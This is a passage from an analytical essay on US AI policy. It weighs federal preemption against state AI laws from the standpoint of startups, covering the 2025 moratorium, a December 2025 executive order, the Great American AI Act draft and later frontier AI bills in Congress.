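Engine estimates that notices, reports and impact assessments cost tens of thousands of dollars upfront, plus ongoing costs. This range is more believable for a small software company, but Engine's guide does not explain how it was calculated. A representative of The App Association, another industry group, conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", but still predicted serious disruption for small businesses.

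### Is the complaint overblown?

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the complaint about differing state laws "rings hollow". They argued that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all coped with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules.

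This is a good answer to the largest AI companies but not to Bhargava, who agreed that those companies could cope with differing state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that, like General Catalyst, profits when startups do, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that small companies can't easily withdraw a product from one state or pass the cost of complying on to customers. The examples from other industries are also weaker than they look, because federal law sets the main safety standards for cars, determines which drugs can be sold and preempts state rules on nutrition labels.

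A stronger reply is that most AI bills never become law. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), states introduced over 1,200 in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight. Jay Obernolte was counting bills when he spoke of "a thousand different State laws" at the hearing. Many of the bills also have nothing to do with most startups. Amba Kak told the subcommittee that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes. Engine accepts that many bills "went nowhere" but argues that a small company can't predict which ones will pass, so it has to watch them all or risk missing one.

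Size thresholds can also protect startups without preempting state laws. SB 53 shows that they can work well, but the exemption in Colorado's 2024 law didn't help small companies selling software, because it depended on how many employees the company using the software had.

### The cost of differences

Bhargava's argument for a national framework depends on the extra cost to startups of differences between state laws, which is only part of the total cost of complying with those laws. Suppose that ten states each require an impact assessment, and that a startup can write one for $20,000. If all ten accept the same document, the startup pays $20,000. If each of the other nine requires changes that cost $2,000, the total is $38,000. Replacing the state laws with a federal law that required the same assessment once would save $18,000. A federal law that required no assessment would save all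 $38,000, but $20,000 of that would come from having less regulation.

None of the published figures isolates the first kind of saving. Crenshaw and Richards give a reason to think it could be small, writing that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind any business that operates nationwide. If a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest one, it already has a single standard, and its real complaint is that the standard is too strict.

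Sometimes a company can do this. According to Richardson and Tanenblatt, California requires four years of records for hiring tools, so a company that keeps them that long also meets Colorado's three-year rule. But New York City requires an independent bias audit and its own form of notice, and keeping records for California satisfies neither requirement.

Differing definitions also cause trouble. SB 189 covers software that ranks job applicants if the ranking affects the outcome, even when a person makes the final choice. California's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The same product could fall under one law and not the other, depending on how carefully a customer's recruiters review its rankings. The startup may need legal advice in both states to learn that it has no obligations in one of them.

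AI may make that advice cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Comparing fifty statutes and adapting one document to several forms seem like tasks these systems could do well. Bhargava has invested in Harvey AI, which sells AI to lawyers. Automation would help less with a law that requires human review or imposes a ban.

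## Has any federal proposal since then offered what he asked for?

Bhargava's testimony contains four requirements for a federal standard. They date from May 2025, and he may judge the later proposals differently himself.

- *One rule.* A company would face the same requirement in every state.
- *Federal duties.* Congress would put its own obligations in place of the state ones, and an agency would have staff able to discuss them with companies.
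- *Light disclosure.* A startup could comply without a legal department.
- *A role for industry.* Startups would help write the rules. In the transcript that Hendrix published, Bhargava warned Laurel Lee against rules that officials create "in a vacuum" or use for "beating up Big Tech".

The moratorium would have offered companies relief from differing state AI laws and no new paperwork, but no federal duties.

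### The executive order of December 2025

After the Senate removed the moratorium, President Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, according to *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*, a summary by the technology vendor Introl.

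An executive order cannot override state law by itself because, unlike a federal statute, it only instructs the executive branch. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside a state procedural rule. A president can tell an agency to use powers that Congress has given it, and valid federal regulations override state law. But Congress had passed no general AI statute that could give an agency such powers.

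The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. It could argue, for example, that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Even a victory would remove only that law, or part of it, and the state could write another. Colorado did so in 2026, within three weeks of a federal court's temporary order against its first AI law.

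Litigation is a poor substitute for the single federal standard Bhargava wanted. A court can strike down a state's disclosure rule but can't replace it with a federal one. While a case is pending, a startup has to decide whether to spend money complying with a law that may be overturned.

Congress was working on narrower bills that month. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including those from AI chatbots. Some would require fuller disclosures or age checks. Such bills bear more directly on the products startups sell than a law on the largest models does, but the broader children's safety bills ran into the same dispute over preemption.

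### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and several other Republicans promised to work with Democrats to enact a national framework, according to Government Technology. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the proposal a "half-measure" that did not address the accountability of AI companies.

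Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the framework omitted general privacy protections and AI's use of personal data. That would be a gap by Bhargava's standards too, since the first disclosure on his list was how a company gathers its data. Butler also pointed out that the framework would not change any federal or state AI law until Congress passed legislation, so although it supported the national standard Bhargava wanted, it did not give companies one to follow.

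### The Great American AI Act

The first detailed attempt was a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026 with the support of two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Both had dealt with Bhargava at the hearing. Obernolte had described his position on the moratorium, and Trahan had asked him what meaningful transparency would look like. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the two representatives' argument that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

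Most of the draft's regulatory duties concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the main ones:

| Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting the model from theft and deciding when to deploy it | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
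| Hire a federally licensed private auditor to check the plan and the company's compliance with it | The same large developers |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its intended use, restrictions, risks and safeguards | All frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers |
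| Refrain from retaliating against workers who report violations of federal AI law | AI companies |
| Disclose AI's part in a mass layoff when it was a substantial factor | Employers who must already give notice of the layoff |

Violations of the frontier transparency rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sue to stop violations and could opt to receive the incident and audit reports. Congress chose a similar arrangement for food labels.

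The preemption clause, section 121, would displace any state or local law "specifically targeting" the development of AI models. It would leave alone generally applicable laws, lawsuits under judge-made common law, and state laws on the use or deployment of AI. The clause would expire three years after enactment, but the summary gives no expiry date for the duties in the table. States would therefore seem to be barred from adding their own rules on model development for three years, then free to go beyond the federal duties, which would remain as a minimum.

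On federal duties, the draft gives Bhargava much of what he wanted. He had complained that a European regulator took startups' documents and never replied. The draft would establish the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. It would also fund test facilities and give small companies access to a national pool of computing power and data. These measures fit his requests for pilot programmes and public research money, but the test facilities are not sandboxes, because the summary doesn't mention relaxing any rules for the companies that use them.

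The draft is also light for startups, because few of its duties would apply to them. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that the frontier requirements will not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations. The draft's closest provision to Bhargava's disclosure rule for smaller developers is a pilot programme in which NIST, the federal standards agency, would create a template for documenting models and their data. The template would save startups some work, but the programme would not require disclosure.

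The draft does much less to give startups one rule. If the 20-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants builds on another firm's model, it would have no frontier duties under the draft. But it would still have to deal with Colorado's disclosures, New York City's bias audits and customers who need information for California's notices, because those rules mostly concern the use of AI in hiring. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the bill as "largely preserving state authority" over deployment and consumer applications, the areas where most of the startups Bhargava described to the subcommittee do business.

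Bhargava had asked for something closer to joint drafting with industry, but the sponsors published a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invites responses from "stakeholders, experts, and the public". Startups could therefore comment, but so could everyone else, including large companies, which can usually afford more people to write comments.

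### What counts as developing a model?

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who had also criticized the moratorium, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance as written. The newsletter Out of Control replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that he had ignored the word "model" in the preemption clause. Model development covers only the model itself, while AI development also includes building any application that uses one. On that reading, the clause would displace far fewer state laws than Bullock feared.

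The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it is less useful to Bhargava's startups, most of which build applications. It also leaves some hard cases. Tennessee's chatbot law, as Engine describes it, covers training AI, which is part of development, while Maine's ban on therapy chatbots regulates use. The clause might therefore suspend Tennessee's law but not Maine's, though both deal with people confiding in chatbots.

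Even if the clause covers only models, it would displace state laws on developing any AI model, while the draft's new transparency duties cover only frontier models. If a court decided that California's law on disclosing training data counts as a law on model development, a small developer would escape the state duty and have no equivalent federal one for three years, although Bhargava wanted a federal disclosure about data.

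### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the six members introduced the frontier section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (LessWrong, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and the model cards that Bhargava had recommended, among other duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors intended its uniform standards to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

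The bill relied on private auditors to keep the rules from going out of date. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supported the bill, argued that "freezing" perfect rules in place wouldn't work and preferred a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Bhargava had a similar worry about detailed rules for models that change every few months. But he suggested having other companies' AI models do some of the testing to save money, which is very different from a market of auditors.

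Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The three proposals of December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

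Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. It would set up a licensing system that requires developers of advanced AI to get approval before releasing a model. It too would use independent verifiers.

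The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

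All three proposals would create the federal oversight that the moratorium lacked. But they would add federal requirements to state ones, so they would not create the single standard Bhargava asked for.

These proposals would probably affect startups mostly indirectly. A startup that builds on other companies' models would have to wait if a regulator took months to approve a new model. Bhargava told Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, that falling behind by even a few months puts a company "behind in a pretty large way". He might accept a quick approval process with expert staff, but the MONITOR Act could repeat the year of silence he complained about in Europe. Limits on capability growth fit his views even less, since he wanted federal policy to preserve a narrow lead over China. SAFE's liability rule could also affect startups directly if "developer" included a company that adapts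 someone else's model.

The executive branch has itself moved toward imposing one of these duties. Hashim and his co-authors report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline does not replace any state's audit law.

### A ceiling or a floor?

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, argued for a ceiling in much the same terms as Bhargava. She warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. A floor would not give companies the certainty for investment that Obernolte called for at the 2025 hearing. He said they were making billion-dollar decisions and needed rules that did not change "every time the winds of political fortune shift".

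The June draft would have provided that certainty for only three years. Houchin saw this as an advantage because an expiry date would keep Congress involved as the technology changed. An investor planning a data centre or a long research programme might mainly see a risk that the rules would change again in 2029 or 2030.

Opponents of a ceiling answer that Congress is too slow to be the only legislature in charge. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, told the 2025 hearing that most new AI legislation should be federal, but "without blanket deregulation or preemption", so that states could keep leading where appropriate. Fu and Phillips-Robins, in their Carnegie Endowment study, also report the argument that rapid change makes state experiments more valuable than uniformity. If one state's audit rule fails, other states can avoid it, but a mistake in a federal ceiling affects the whole country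 until Congress corrects it.

A ceiling's effect would depend largely on which state laws it covered. One limited to the largest models would save companies relatively little, because state laws on those models are already fairly similar. A ceiling that also covered chatbots, hiring and health care would help Bhargava's companies most, but it would need federal rules on the same subjects to meet his request for guardrails. The June draft applied its ceiling to model development, and the December proposals have no ceiling.

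### What the elections change

Before the elections, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the last weeks of the old Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, mentioned one that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was reportedly writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but a deal looked far off in October. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when any bills that have not passed will expire and have to be reintroduced.

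Democratic leaders will then choose which bills reach the floor. That makes another moratorium without federal protections very unlikely and helps members such as Kim Schrier who want those protections before preemption.

But Democrats can't easily pass a floor alone, because they would still need sixty votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto the bill. Republicans could ask for preemption in return for their votes, which would bring back something like the June bargain between Obernolte and Trahan. If the deal covered only frontier models again, Bhargava's startups would still have to follow each state's rules on the products they sell.
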